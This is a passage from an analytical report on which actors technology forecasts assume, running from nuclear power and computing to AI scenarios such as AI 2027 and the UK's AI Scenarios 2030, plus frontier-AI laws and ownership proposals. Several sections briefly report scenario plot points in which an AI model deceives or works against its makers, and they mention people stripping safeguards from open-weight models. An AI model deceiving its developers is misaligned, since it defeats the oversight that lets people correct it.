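Fye and colleagues came close to recording the kind of actor each forecast assumed. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) lists their nine attributes, which include the maturity of the technology, the region the forecast was about and the type of publication. The type of publication shows whether a government or an industry body issued the forecast, but not whom the forecast expected to act. In a 2012 extension of the work, Mullins checked 1,055 forecasts and found that accuracy depended on chance or on something the data did not capture. Assumptions about the actor could be one of the missing factors, but so could many other things.

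Luu attributes some futurists' poor results to applying one big idea, such as endless exponential growth, to every subject and not studying their past errors. Those who did well knew their subject deeply, but Luu picked them from memory, so their scores are weak evidence about experts in general. Wise found that Americans predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself. Effects depend more on who adopts a technology, so this weakly suggests that actors matter.

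Recent work on AI forecasts also leaves out the actor. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range questions, how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists typically said about 9 per cent and the superforecasters about 2, and AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, but the question did not ask who would build the system. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, still counts finding accurate forecasters on AI among the field's big challenges.

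The closest precedent for recording which actor a forecast assumes applies to new scenarios rather than old forecasts. In *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010), the National Research Council advised people who write alternative futures to state the possible source of a disruptive technology.

### How to record the actor

For each forecast, a scorer could fill the gap by also recording the actor it assumed, the actor that in fact led, any blocking actors, the scoring date, and the answer to the test question. The table shows these entries for three forecasts from the case histories.

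| | Computer utility | Nuclear capacity | Modified crops in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Drucker, 1967: in twenty years a large company would be about as likely to own a computer as a steam-generating plant | Goodman and Krymm, 1975: 3,600 GW worldwide in 2000 | OTA, 1984: public attitudes would matter little, and less in Europe than in America |
| Actor assumed | Firms selling computing | A planner, in a state or a utility, who picks the cheapest plant | Firms |
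| Actual leading actor | Firms selling computers | States and utilities | Firms |
| Blocking actors | Telephone companies and regulators, in part | Courts, utility commissions, lenders | Supermarkets, campaigners, governments |
| Scoring date | 1987 | 2000 | 2004 (the forecast gave none) |
| Right if only the actors change? | No, mainly a cost error | No, still more than twice too high because of demand | Probably yes |

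Another reader could object to several of these entries. OTA's ranking of influences on the industry is only loosely a forecast, and someone else might have scored it as of 1996, when British shoppers were still buying modified tomato paste. Two people should therefore code every forecast independently. They should record the assumed actor from the original text before looking up the outcome, because anyone who knows that supermarkets stopped the crops will easily notice that a forecast leaves them out.

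The two readers' agreement needs a correction for chance. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each blame the actor in 20 of 100 forecasts and agree on 80 of the 100. Readers who picked their 20 at random would agree on about 68, so κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. The two readers would share only ten of the 20 cases each had picked, so the definition of an actor error would need more work.

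No one has yet estimated what share of failed technology forecasts went wrong because they assumed the wrong kind of actor, but Mullins's spreadsheet could be used to make a rough first estimate. It gives the wording and source of every forecast, and 81 of its 128 technology forecasts failed. If readers attributed 20 per cent of those failures to the wrong choice of actor, the true share among similar failed forecasts would probably lie between about 11 and 29 per cent.

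They would also have to code the 47 forecasts that succeeded, because a forecast can come true even when a different actor than expected brings it about. If the wrong actor appears as often in the successful forecasts as in the failed ones, then naming the wrong actor is common but does little harm.

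## Theories of which kind of actor prevails

Naming the wrong actor counts as a forecaster's mistake only if somebody at the time could have worked out the right one. Economists, management scholars and political scientists have proposed several theories that might have helped forecasters do so. Some are about who invents a technology, others are about who profits from it, and one is about who can prevent a change.

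### The price of the smallest useful unit

Motives matter only for actors who can pay. An actor can enter a technology only if

cost of the smallest useful unit < what that actor can spend

The Altair kit of 1975 cost just under $400, which many engineers and students could afford. In a nuclear forecast from the same year, Goodman and Krymm estimated that a reactor would save about $70 a year per kilowatt and repay its extra building cost in three to four years. For a one-gigawatt reactor, the extra cost alone would have been $210 million to $280 million more than an ordinary power station, enough to buy half a million Altairs.

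| Unit | Price | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Altair computer kit, 1975 | Just under $400 | Hobbyists |
| One-gigawatt reactor, 1975 | More than $200 million | States and large utilities |
| Basic home biology equipment, 2005 | About $1,000, second-hand | Hobbyists |

Individuals could buy an Altair without pooling their money, but pooling does not help much with a reactor. The 8,000 people who backed the glowing plant gave about $60 each. At that rate, covering the extra cost of one reactor would take more than three million backers, and a partly funded reactor would generate no electricity.

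Biology fits the rule poorly. In 2005, home biology equipment cost less than the Altair's inflation-adjusted price of about $1,400, yet hobbyists did not come to lead biotechnology. The rule holds only if the unit is something its owner can use or sell. An enthusiast could use a computer as soon as it ran a program, but a bench of second-hand biology equipment was only a start. The glowing-plant group had about 500 times the price of such a bench to spend and still failed. Developing a medicine costs far more than that group had.

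### When users build for themselves

An actor who can pay also needs a reason to. Baldwin and von Hippel (2011), in *Modeling a Paradigm Shift*, assume that people innovate when they expect the result to be worth more to them than it costs:

V > d + c + u + t

V is the value to the innovator and d is the cost of working out the design. The other costs are c for communicating with people outside the innovator's organisation, u for production, and t for transactions such as patents, contracts and collecting payment.

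Suppose a design costs $1 million to develop, not counting production and transaction costs. A single user who values it at $500 will not attempt it. A company that clears $300 from each of 5,000 buyers has $1.5 million to spend on the design and on finding the buyers. An open project, whose members share their work and give the result away, could also develop it if 2,500 people each did $400 worth of work on a part they wanted anyway. This works only if the design can be split into parts that cost little to exchange.

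A large user can afford designs that a small one cannot. On this reasoning, the US Air Force was the user behind SAGE, because an air-defence computer was worth more to it than the design cost. No business would have paid for the design at the time. This stretches Baldwin and von Hippel's theory, which defines users as firms and individuals, but it gives a reason for the state to develop a technology before businesses do.

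Many users want something of their own because their needs differ, while mass manufacturers design for large groups. Von Hippel (2005), in *Democratizing Innovation*, argues that these users often don't hire a specialist because the specialist's interests differ from theirs. A custom bootmaker, for instance, would rather use materials already in stock than learn a new way to join a boot for one climber. Some people also enjoy doing the work themselves. Knowledge of users' needs is also "sticky", meaning expensive to pass on, so users tend to develop products that do something new, while manufacturers tend to improve familiar ones. Windsurfers in Hawaii, for example, kept losing their boards in mid-air until one of them, Larry Stanley, tried footstraps in 1978. Others fitted them within days, and manufacturers later built such changes into a large share of the boards they sold. Once enough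 users want the same thing, a manufacturer can supply it more cheaply.

The theory that users develop technology for themselves fits computing well. Users wrote more than half of the commands on MIT's shared computer, and members of the Homebrew Computer Club built machines that no company sold. The theory also fits the early internet, where people who wanted email and mailing lists made them. It fails for reactors and modified crops. Every household wants the same electricity, and most maize growers with the same insect problem want the same seed, so few users would gain from designing their own. In medicine, researchers developed gene splicing partly for their own work, but diabetics all needed the same insulin, and companies made it.

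Von Hippel's evidence comes disproportionately from fields where users are known to be inventive. Users developed about 80 per cent of the most important innovations in scientific instruments, for example. In a representative British survey that Baldwin and von Hippel cite, only 6.2 per cent of people had recently developed or modified a consumer product.

### When volunteers can coordinate

An open project needs some way to decide who does what, which companies do through managers and markets do through prices. Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, argues that volunteers can do without both under three conditions. The work must divide into parts that people can do independently, most of the parts must be small, and somebody must be able to reject bad contributions and combine the rest with little effort. Tens of thousands of people had mapped craters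 on Mars in this way, five minutes at a time. Benkler thought novels would mostly be hard to produce this way.

Internet software met all three of Benkler's conditions, because engineers could write one protocol without rewriting the others and could test it by running it. A reactor meets none of them, and biology meets the first but not the last, since checking a stranger's engineered bacterium is slow and expensive. Benkler also made cheap equipment a precondition, which is the same as the entry rule.

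Even where volunteers can coordinate, they may not keep the lead. One of Benkler's examples was the Open Directory Project, whose 40,000 volunteers, in his judgement, ran a web directory more efficiently than Yahoo's paid editors ran theirs. The project closed in 2017, long after most people had turned to Google's automated search. Benkler had explicitly not claimed that volunteers would replace firms.

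### When large firms take over

William Abernathy and James Utterback developed the best-known account of how an industry matures. According to Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, a new product is at first crude and expensive, nobody is sure what it should be like, and many firms try different versions. Eventually one version satisfies most buyers and becomes the dominant design. Firms then compete on price, factories become specialised and expensive, and companies that cannot produce cheaply fail or merge, typically leaving four or five firms.

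Cars are Utterback's main example. The number of American car makers peaked at 75 in 1923, the year Dodge introduced an all-steel closed body. By 1926 four cars in five had one, and by 1930, 35 firms had left the industry.

The first half of this account fits personal computers. Small firms sold incompatible machines until IBM's 1981 design became the standard. But many companies copied the design, and much of the power passed to Intel and Microsoft, which supplied the parts that every imitator needed.

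The account fits the other technologies less well. The reactor industry never had a period of many small entrants, and reactors became more expensive as builders gained experience. In biotechnology, the number of specialised American firms was still growing twenty years after the first gene splicing. Each drug is a separate product, so no single design could dominate the industry.

Inventors often lose out even when they have the right product. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, Teece attributes this to how easily others can copy the invention and who owns what it takes to sell it, such as factories, distribution and repair services. The British company EMI brought the CAT scanner, which makes cross-sectional X-ray images of the body, to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. Competitors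 copied the machine's essential features, and General Electric, which already sold and serviced medical equipment, soon led the market. In 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to sell itself.

Teece explains the personal computer the same way. MITS, which made the Altair, had neither a strong patent nor a sales network, and it soon disappeared. IBM's machine used ordinary parts, but the company's name guaranteed shelf space and led others to write software. By mid-1983 buyers could choose from at least 3,000 add-on products.

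Teece's theory also bears on two of the biotechnology forecasts. It implies that where patents protect a product well, as they do for many new chemicals, the inventor can license the product and needs no factory of its own. Genentech did this with insulin. A forecaster who had reasoned this way in 1984 would have given less weight to Japan's skill in fermentation. In Britain, sellers of genetically modified food needed space on supermarket shelves. Teece expected the owner of such a bottleneck to take most of the profit, but the supermarkets refused the product. The theory would have led a forecaster to consider the supermarkets, but not to predict their refusal.

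Teece's framework is about firms that try to profit from an innovation, so it works less well for the internet. TCP/IP was free to copy, and neither ARPA nor the engineers who wrote it tried to profit from it.

### Counting the actors who can refuse

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) studies why some governments change their laws more easily than others. He defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed for a change. A change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. Adding a veto player can therefore shrink the set of possible changes but never enlarge it, and it makes no difference if the new player agrees with the others. Change is harder when there are more veto players, when they want different things, and when each is more united internally.

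Every new reactor needed fresh consent, so each was a change in this sense. In the United States the federal regulator, the courts, the state utility commissions and sometimes a county could each refuse something a plant needed, and they had different aims. France also had several bodies, but engineers from the same schools ran them, so for this purpose they were close to a single player. Genetically modified crops in Europe also fit, because refusals by several governments were enough to stop new approvals between 1998 and 2004. The Soviet ministries that blocked Glushkov's computer network are another example.

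The theory explains less about what happens next. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes a common expectation that countries with more veto players keep to a policy better but adapt it worse. Reactor orders followed the opposite pattern. France, with few veto players, kept ordering reactors that its own review had found unnecessary, while American utilities cancelled theirs. This is probably because the cancellations were business decisions by separate companies, which Tsebelis's theory does not cover. The theory also does not cover British supermarkets, whose consent no law required.

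Veto player models also estimate how likely a change is, not which change will occur, as *Veto players in presidential regimes* notes. A forecaster who counted the vetoes in 1970 could have expected delays to American reactors, but could not have predicted how many utilities would abandon them.

### Why a forecast needs a sequence

Each theory fits some periods of a technology's history better than others, because the leading actor changes.

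| Technology | Leading actors, in order |
|---|---|
| Computers | The state as funder and firms as builders (1950s); firms (1960s); hobbyists, for personal computers only (about 1975–77); firms |
| Internet | The state as funder and a network of people as builder (1970s and 1980s); firms (from the 1990s) |
| Nuclear power | States (1950s); private utilities in America and mostly state companies elsewhere (1960s and 1970s); mainly states and state companies (now) |
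| Biotechnology | The state as funder of research (to the mid-1970s); start-ups and established firms together |

The internet comes closest to a simple sequence from state funding to enthusiasts to firms, though the state paid the salaries of most of its enthusiasts. Personal computers had an enthusiast stage, but by then firms had led computing for more than a decade. Nuclear power and biotechnology had no enthusiast stage because no enthusiast could afford a useful unit. The order can also reverse, as when American utilities stopped ordering reactors and governments elsewhere kept ordering them.

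A forecaster in 1965 could have written the sequence as a set of conditions. Firms will sell computing as long as a computer costs more than a household can spend. If the price falls to a few hundred dollars, enthusiasts will buy first, because they will accept a machine that does little. Once their orders show that a market exists, larger firms will sell finished machines to everyone else. Even without dates, this forecast would have been right about 1967, 1976 and 1985. A forecast that named only hobbyists would have been right for about two years, during the middle stage, which a forecast that named only firms would have missed.

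Chance events can also determine which firm leads. During the Second World War the American government told typewriter makers to produce arms instead. IBM's factory was in an area with no labour shortage, so IBM could keep making electric typewriters, nearly all of which went to government and military offices. Utterback reports that its competitors returned to the market after the war with their old mechanical designs.

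### Theories that came after the facts

Scholars built most of these theories from cases whose outcomes they already knew. One of the five can explain almost any result, since von Hippel's fits if users led, Benkler's if volunteers did, and Teece's if a late imitator won. The entry rule also relies on hindsight, because it fits biology only if one picks the useful unit after the fact. Even the contents of a theory can shift. Akiike (2013), in *Where is Abernathy and Utterback Model?*, found that the 1978 article scholars usually cite did not explicitly show the dominant design, and that the familiar version of the model draws on three separate works.

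A few claims were made before the outcome was known. Teece wrote that IBM "may have irreversibly eclipsed Apple" in personal computers. IBM sold its personal computer business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005, and Apple still makes computers. Teece also thought the United States was unlikely to succeed in the long run by designing products and leaving other countries to manufacture them. Apple and the chip designer Nvidia now work this way and are among the most valuable companies in the world. A defender of Teece could reply that their products are hard to copy, which in his theory protects a designer, but the defender would be making that judgment after seeing who made the money.

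Utterback cites George White's 1978 argument that people can recognise a dominant design early. Such a design removes a technical limit without adding new ones, makes other innovations more valuable, opens new markets and builds on existing operations. In 1985, it would have been hard to use these criteria to choose between the network protocols TCP/IP and OSI, which an expert committee had just found functionally equivalent. The important difference was that TCP/IP already had working software.

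Baldwin and von Hippel predicted in 2011 that innovation by users and open projects would grow relative to innovation by producers in most of the economy. They gave no figure or date, so nobody can score the prediction strictly.

The entry rule is easier to test because it uses only a price and a budget, but the price must be a future one. If Greenberger had applied the rule in 1964, he would have used the computer prices he expected and still named large firms.

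## Which actors current AI scenarios assume

Unlike most earlier technology forecasters, writers on the future of AI usually say who they think will act, because much of their disagreement is about who will control the technology. They write mostly about frontier developers, the organisations that train some of the most capable AI models. Some also discuss open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

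Six works cover most of the range. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story of superhuman AI as a best guess at what might happen. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecasts a US government AI project. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect human and organisational change to set the pace. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anybody seizing it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) recommends a form of ownership for companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five stories for officials to test policies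 against, without estimating how likely each is.

| | Who builds | Who can stop it | Who spreads it | Who has little or no part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | One American company, with a state-backed Chinese rival | The US president and executive branch | The leading company, when it chooses to release a model | Open-weight developers, US state governments, courts |
| Aschenbrenner | A US government project, racing China | The US government | The US government and its allies | Companies that stay independent of the state |
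| Kapoor and colleagues | Developers in general | Regulators, professions, organisations that decline to adopt | Organisations, at their own pace | A single dominant developer |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Competing companies and states | Nobody acting alone | Anyone who replaces people with AI | A leader strong enough to change course |
| Bostrom | One or several companies with shareholders worldwide | The host government | The companies, under each country's rules | Open-weight developers |
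| Government Office for Science | From two American companies to many firms in several countries | Mainly the US and Chinese governments | Businesses and public services | The UK government, by design |

### One company in front

Kokotajlo and colleagues invented a company called OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one, and imagined its competitors three to nine months behind. In their scenario, China's best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. China's leader then starts to merge the country's researchers and computers into a collective around DeepCent. By August 2027, OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent has 10 per cent.

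American companies together have 70 per cent, so OpenBrain's domestic competitors hold half of the world total, but they hardly affect the plot. They ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain, but by then it already has the president's support. The White House draws up a plan to seize their data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50 per cent.

In AI 2027, competitors matter little because AI has begun to do the research. In September 2027 OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress each week as humans alone would make in a year, so a rival two months behind is eight or nine years of human-pace progress behind. At the 2024 pace, two months would be an ordinary commercial lead. Readers who doubt that AI will improve itself this quickly therefore have much less reason to accept the assumption of a single leading company. In July 2025 the group behind the scenario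 added a year and a half to its median forecast for when AI will outperform the best human programmers.

In AI 2027, managers at the fictional AI company OpenBrain keep the executive branch informed because it is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". The president considers nationalising the company in February 2027 but decides against it on the advice of technology executives. In October, after a whistleblower reveals that the newest model may be working against its makers, the government puts its own people on a joint management committee. Congress sends subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause, but neither has direct control.

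Aschenbrenner expected the state to take a larger role, with some kind of government project beginning by 2027 or 2028. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that Washington would not leave a technology of such military importance to start-ups with poor security. The project would not have to involve formal nationalisation, since companies might work for the government as aircraft makers do. A year later Bostrom knew of no frontier AI project run by a national government, at least publicly, though Aschenbrenner's date has not yet passed. Computing moved in the opposite direction, from a state that paid for nearly everything to firms with their own customers, so a forecast that firms will give way to the state needs a strong reason. Aschenbrenner's reason was that AI would become a decisive weapon, which again depends on rapid progress.

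### Organisations that adopt slowly

Kapoor and colleagues also call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they differ over what happens outside the laboratory. They accuse many AI company leaders, and some of the industry's harshest critics, of assuming that superintelligence would remove every obstacle. In one of their examples, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so how quickly patients benefit depends on regulators, hospitals and the people who run the trials. They do not treat those obstacles as fixed, and they want institutions to look for safe ways to speed up trials.

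Narayanan and Kapoor began the argument with *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they compared their view with *AI 2027* and explained why a middle ground is hard to find.

The main disagreement is about work a company can do without anyone else's consent. A hospital has to agree before AI changes how it treats patients, but OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself and uses them for its own research. Slow adoption elsewhere would not delay that research, though it might reduce the revenue that funds it. Kapoor and colleagues accept that they must test this possibility. They think AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, and in their first trials expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents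 wrote. The team plans to repeat the trials regularly because the models keep improving.

The actors they describe resemble those in the case of genetically modified crops in Europe, where the seeds worked but supermarkets still refused the crops. They say less about which developer leads. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, and if a single company or government kept the best ones for itself, much of their programme for managing risks would need rethinking.

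### Loss of influence without a culprit

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to pay some attention to what people want. Voting and consumer choice add to this pressure. If AI can do the work, earn the money and fight the wars, institutions need people less and can neglect them more safely. The effects on companies and governments reinforce one another. A company that has replaced its staff can spend some of the profit on lobbying for rules that favour it, and a government that collects its taxes from such companies has a reason to agree.

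Nobody in this account has to plan the result. Each manager who replaces a department, and each minister who allows it, may be acting sensibly, and a company that refuses may lose business to one that does not. A forecaster can't name one actor who will decide the outcome, because it comes from competition among all of them.

One objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that people could use reliable AI systems to defend their own interests, for example to follow legislation or organise politically. That would help only those with access to good systems and some remaining power to use. A stronger objection is that states have restrained competition before, through labour law and antitrust. Their argument holds only if such restraints weaken before governments notice the danger, which is possible but not certain. One Government Office for Science scenario includes a mild form of their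 idea, in which managers overrule AI less and less often and human influence over decisions erodes.

### Ownership by shareholders around the world

Bostrom prefers AI developers to be companies whose shares people and governments everywhere can buy, which is close to the present arrangement. The alternatives include an American "Manhattan Project" competing with a Chinese one, a non-profit or public benefit corporation, and international bodies modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, which ran communications satellites.

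In one version of Bostrom's proposal, foreign governments, including rivals, could buy shares in a single American AI company, up to perhaps 20 per cent per country. Some classes of share would carry more votes than others. The US government could still ban dangerous products or stop the development of new models, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special punitive taxes. The company could spread its data centres across several countries, which could seize them as a last resort if the US broke that promise. Bostrom thinks powerful people who own shares would have a personal reason to protect everyone's property rights, and that a rival state with a share of the profits might be less inclined to race.

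Bostrom then compares inequality under the two kinds of ownership, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction p of the world shares something equally and nobody else has any, then

Gini = 1 − p

Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a project owned equally by all Americans would have a global Gini coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, selling shares to the world would be slightly more equal than American public ownership.

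The comparison favours shares a little too much. It assumes that an AI company would be as widely owned as shares in general, but a private company may have only a few hundred important investors. Voting power would also depend on the amount invested or the class of share, so a poor country could receive dividends and have almost no say. Bostrom concedes the point about votes, but replies that such countries would probably have even less influence over a purely American project.

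The proposal relies on the host government keeping its word when it would be most tempted to break it. Aschenbrenner expected a government in that position to step in, and *AI 2027* depicts one doing so.

### The British scenarios before and after DeepSeek

The Government Office for Science builds its scenarios from six critical uncertainties, factors that are both influential and hard to predict. One is "distribution and model access", scored from 1, where a few companies and countries monopolise the frontier, to 5, where many compete there and everyone can afford the results. The others are capability, security, adoption, worker displacement and global cooperation.

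| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | The frontier in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | The US has a narrow lead, and open-weight models are closer to the best |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | American, European and Chinese suppliers compete |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | Several American companies lead |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | Two American companies dominate, and open-weight models are 18 months behind |
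| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | An American public-private partnership leads a nationalised Chinese industry |

The Office wrote its first set of scenarios in 2023 and published it in April 2025. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost a fraction as much to train as Western ones. The Office cites this release and China's later lead in open-weight models as one reason for a new set, along with faster progress, heavier investment and a change in American policy.

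After DeepSeek one might expect the new set to show many developers keeping up while progress continues. The revision went the other way. Open Frontier descends from a 2023 scenario called AI Wild West, whose capability score was 3. The Office lowered it to 1, so that a crowded frontier now comes with a slowdown. It also raised the access score of its other slow scenario from 1, to 2 according to the annex on changes and to 3 according to the scenario itself. No scenario now combines a capability score above 1 with a distribution score above 3. (The scores are relative, and even a 1 means systems far more capable than those of 2026.)

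The Office reasons that rapid progress probably requires the money, data and computers of the largest companies, and that slower progress gives others time to catch up. It also acknowledges that the gap between open-weight and closed models narrowed during a period of rapid progress. That counts against assuming that many developers can compete at the frontier only if progress slows, and a sixth scenario with many developers and fast progress would have been useful.

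The Department of Health and Social Care treated advanced AI as a certainty and kept only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios for its own planning. It dropped Open Frontier because of that scenario's capability score, which left no scenario with many developers at the frontier.

Distribution is also hard to score because it combines who builds the best systems with who can use them. Take-Off puts the leading American companies under one partnership, yet scores higher than Transformation Economy, in which two companies compete. This may be because the public in Take-Off can use affordable systems about six months behind the frontier.

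*Take-Off* closely resembles *AI 2027*. Both have a nationalised Chinese effort, a deceptive American model, a leaked memo and delayed access for allied governments. In both, a small lead could leave an adversary "blind and defenceless" against cyberattacks. The British team seems to have borrowed from the earlier story, so the two scenarios' agreement that a fast take-off means one American project is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

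### Developers and laws in December 2026

The Government Office for Science lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI as the main American developers, with closely matched systems and frequent releases. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. None has a lead like OpenBrain's. All three have stronger unreleased models, though, so outsiders cannot fully judge how far apart they are.

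In China, the Office names DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and describes all three as effectively public-private partnerships. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models on one independent index. The Office estimated in June that an open-weight model matches a closed one after about three months. Open-weight models must be further behind the unreleased American models.

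Open weights also give hobbyists and small companies a role that most of the scenarios leave out. They cannot train a frontier model, but they can adapt one for their own purposes, remove its safeguards, and run it without the developer's permission. A government that wanted to stop them would have no single company to approach.

American states have become minor blocking actors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect the same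 day. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, a first for an American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These laws mostly require companies to disclose information. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which New York's law begins to apply, so it will not stop a company determined to continue. But courts, journalists and federal officials can act on published frameworks and audits. In *AI 2027*, the public learns of the dangerous model only because an employee leaks a memo.

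### The argument over government stakes

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed making the US government a co-owner of the leading AI developers. The biggest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent on their stock, in shares, to a new sovereign wealth fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The fund would pay dividends and provide money for housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

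The bill would also change who makes decisions at AI companies with annual revenue of at least $200 million, the threshold that Yang reported on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026), drawing on Bloomberg. The government would have as many board seats as the other owners and could block decisions that harm the public. This arrangement resembles the joint committee that the government sets up in *AI 2027*, but Sanders wants to establish it by law and before an emergency.

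It would also do what Bostrom wants governments to promise not to do. The result would not be especially unequal on Bostrom's own measure, since Americans would own half of each company and existing shareholders the other half. Combined holdings are never more unequal than the weighted average of the two groups' holdings, so the Gini coefficient would be at most about 0.94 if the companies' shares were held as widely as shares in general. Bostrom's stronger argument is that foreign investors who had seen Washington take half of a company would not trust its promise to leave the rest alone.

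Opponents in the United States have a different worry. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, objects that the plan combines major government control with an incentive to keep the companies from ever failing. The concern is reasonable, because a government that pays for housing out of AI shares loses money whenever it delays a product, and it might protect its own companies from new competitors. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, since it both promoted and regulated reactors. Sanders could answer that Congress is already failing to regulate the industry, and that a vote on the board is better than nothing.

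A small state shareholding in an AI company would give the public some of the profits but no power to block anything, so the list of actors would stay the same. Half of the votes would make the state both a builder and an actor that can block decisions. None of the British scenarios includes that arrangement. In two of them the US government influences the companies without taking full ownership, and in Take-Off it forms a partnership with them.

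Interest in public ownership extends beyond the left. Earlier in June, Wallstreetcn ran a headline saying that President Trump supported government stakes in the top AI companies. Sanders told reporters that he had not discussed the bill with the administration but thought it had support in both parties. He blamed Congress's inaction on the industry, which he said spends unlimited money on campaign advertising against any member who starts talking about regulation. If he is right, the companies are blocking state intervention, whereas in *AI 2027* OpenBrain's competitors beg for it.

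Yang judged in June that the bill was far from certain to become law. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so Sanders would have to reintroduce the proposal. As of December 2026, a half share for the public is therefore a possibility worth including in forecasts, but not the expected outcome.

### Few developers or many?

Cost is the main reason to expect few frontier developers. The Government Office for Science cites an estimate that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which excludes hobbyists and nearly all companies. Even fewer companies supply the chips. Nvidia has 92 per cent of the market for graphics processors, which run most AI, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes more than 70 per cent of the world's contract-manufactured chips. The Office does not assign probabilities to its scenarios, but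 it forecasts that the frontier market will remain highly concentrated towards 2030, which fits poorly with Open Frontier.

Rapid progress makes a short lead more valuable. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every D months. A developer that is L months behind then has models that manage tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(L/D)

The Office quotes measurements by the evaluator METR of how long a software task AI models can complete. The length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. At that rate, the models of a developer three months behind the leader can complete tasks half as long as the leader's. With the older estimate of a doubling every seven months, they could complete tasks three-quarters as long. The 18-month delay in Transformation Economy would mean a gap in task length of about 6 times at the slower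 rate and 64 times at the faster one. These measurements are weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

The case for assuming many actors starts with what happens after a model is trained. The Office remarks that three months matters in a race between developers but very little for society's adoption of AI. A hospital that takes two years to introduce a system will hardly be affected by whether its supplier was first. The Office also expects capabilities behind the frontier to become cheap and common, which is why Kapoor and colleagues want defences that still work when capable models are widespread. DeepSeek showed that a company with less money could come close to the leaders, though it still had to buy or rent many chips.

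The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has also drawn up scenarios, which it charts by the speed of progress and by how concentrated advanced development is. In one, The Plateau, a shortage of data slows progress, American investment stalls, and Europe builds on open-source work with smaller models that run locally. As in Open Frontier, smaller actors get their chance when progress slows.

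Even if only a few companies built the most advanced AI, many other actors could still slow or block it. A few companies built most of the world's reactors, but nuclear forecasts still went wrong, partly because courts, utility commissions and lenders could delay or stop a plant. AI depends on data centres, electricity, chips and customers, and other people can withhold each of them. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop new AI infrastructure, according to Yang. The Government Office for Science allows public opposition to slow adoption, but in all five of its scenarios it assumes that neither regulation nor a public backlash prevents the events it describes. Goodman and Krymm's maximum case for nuclear power rested on a similar assumption, but they at least published a reference case beside it.

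## What happens to an AI scenario when its actors are changed

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project rewrites its own *AI 2027* scenario to give OpenBrain, the fictional company in the lead, two strong American competitors. These companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are each only a month behind.

### *AI 2027* with three close companies

The author kept the original dates, so superhuman AI still arrives in 2027. When the group published *AI 2027*, it considered 2027 the single most likely year, though not its median forecast. The author expects events would be similar if the story began in 2030 or 2035, because the plot depends more on how fast AI improves once it can do research than on when it reaches that point.

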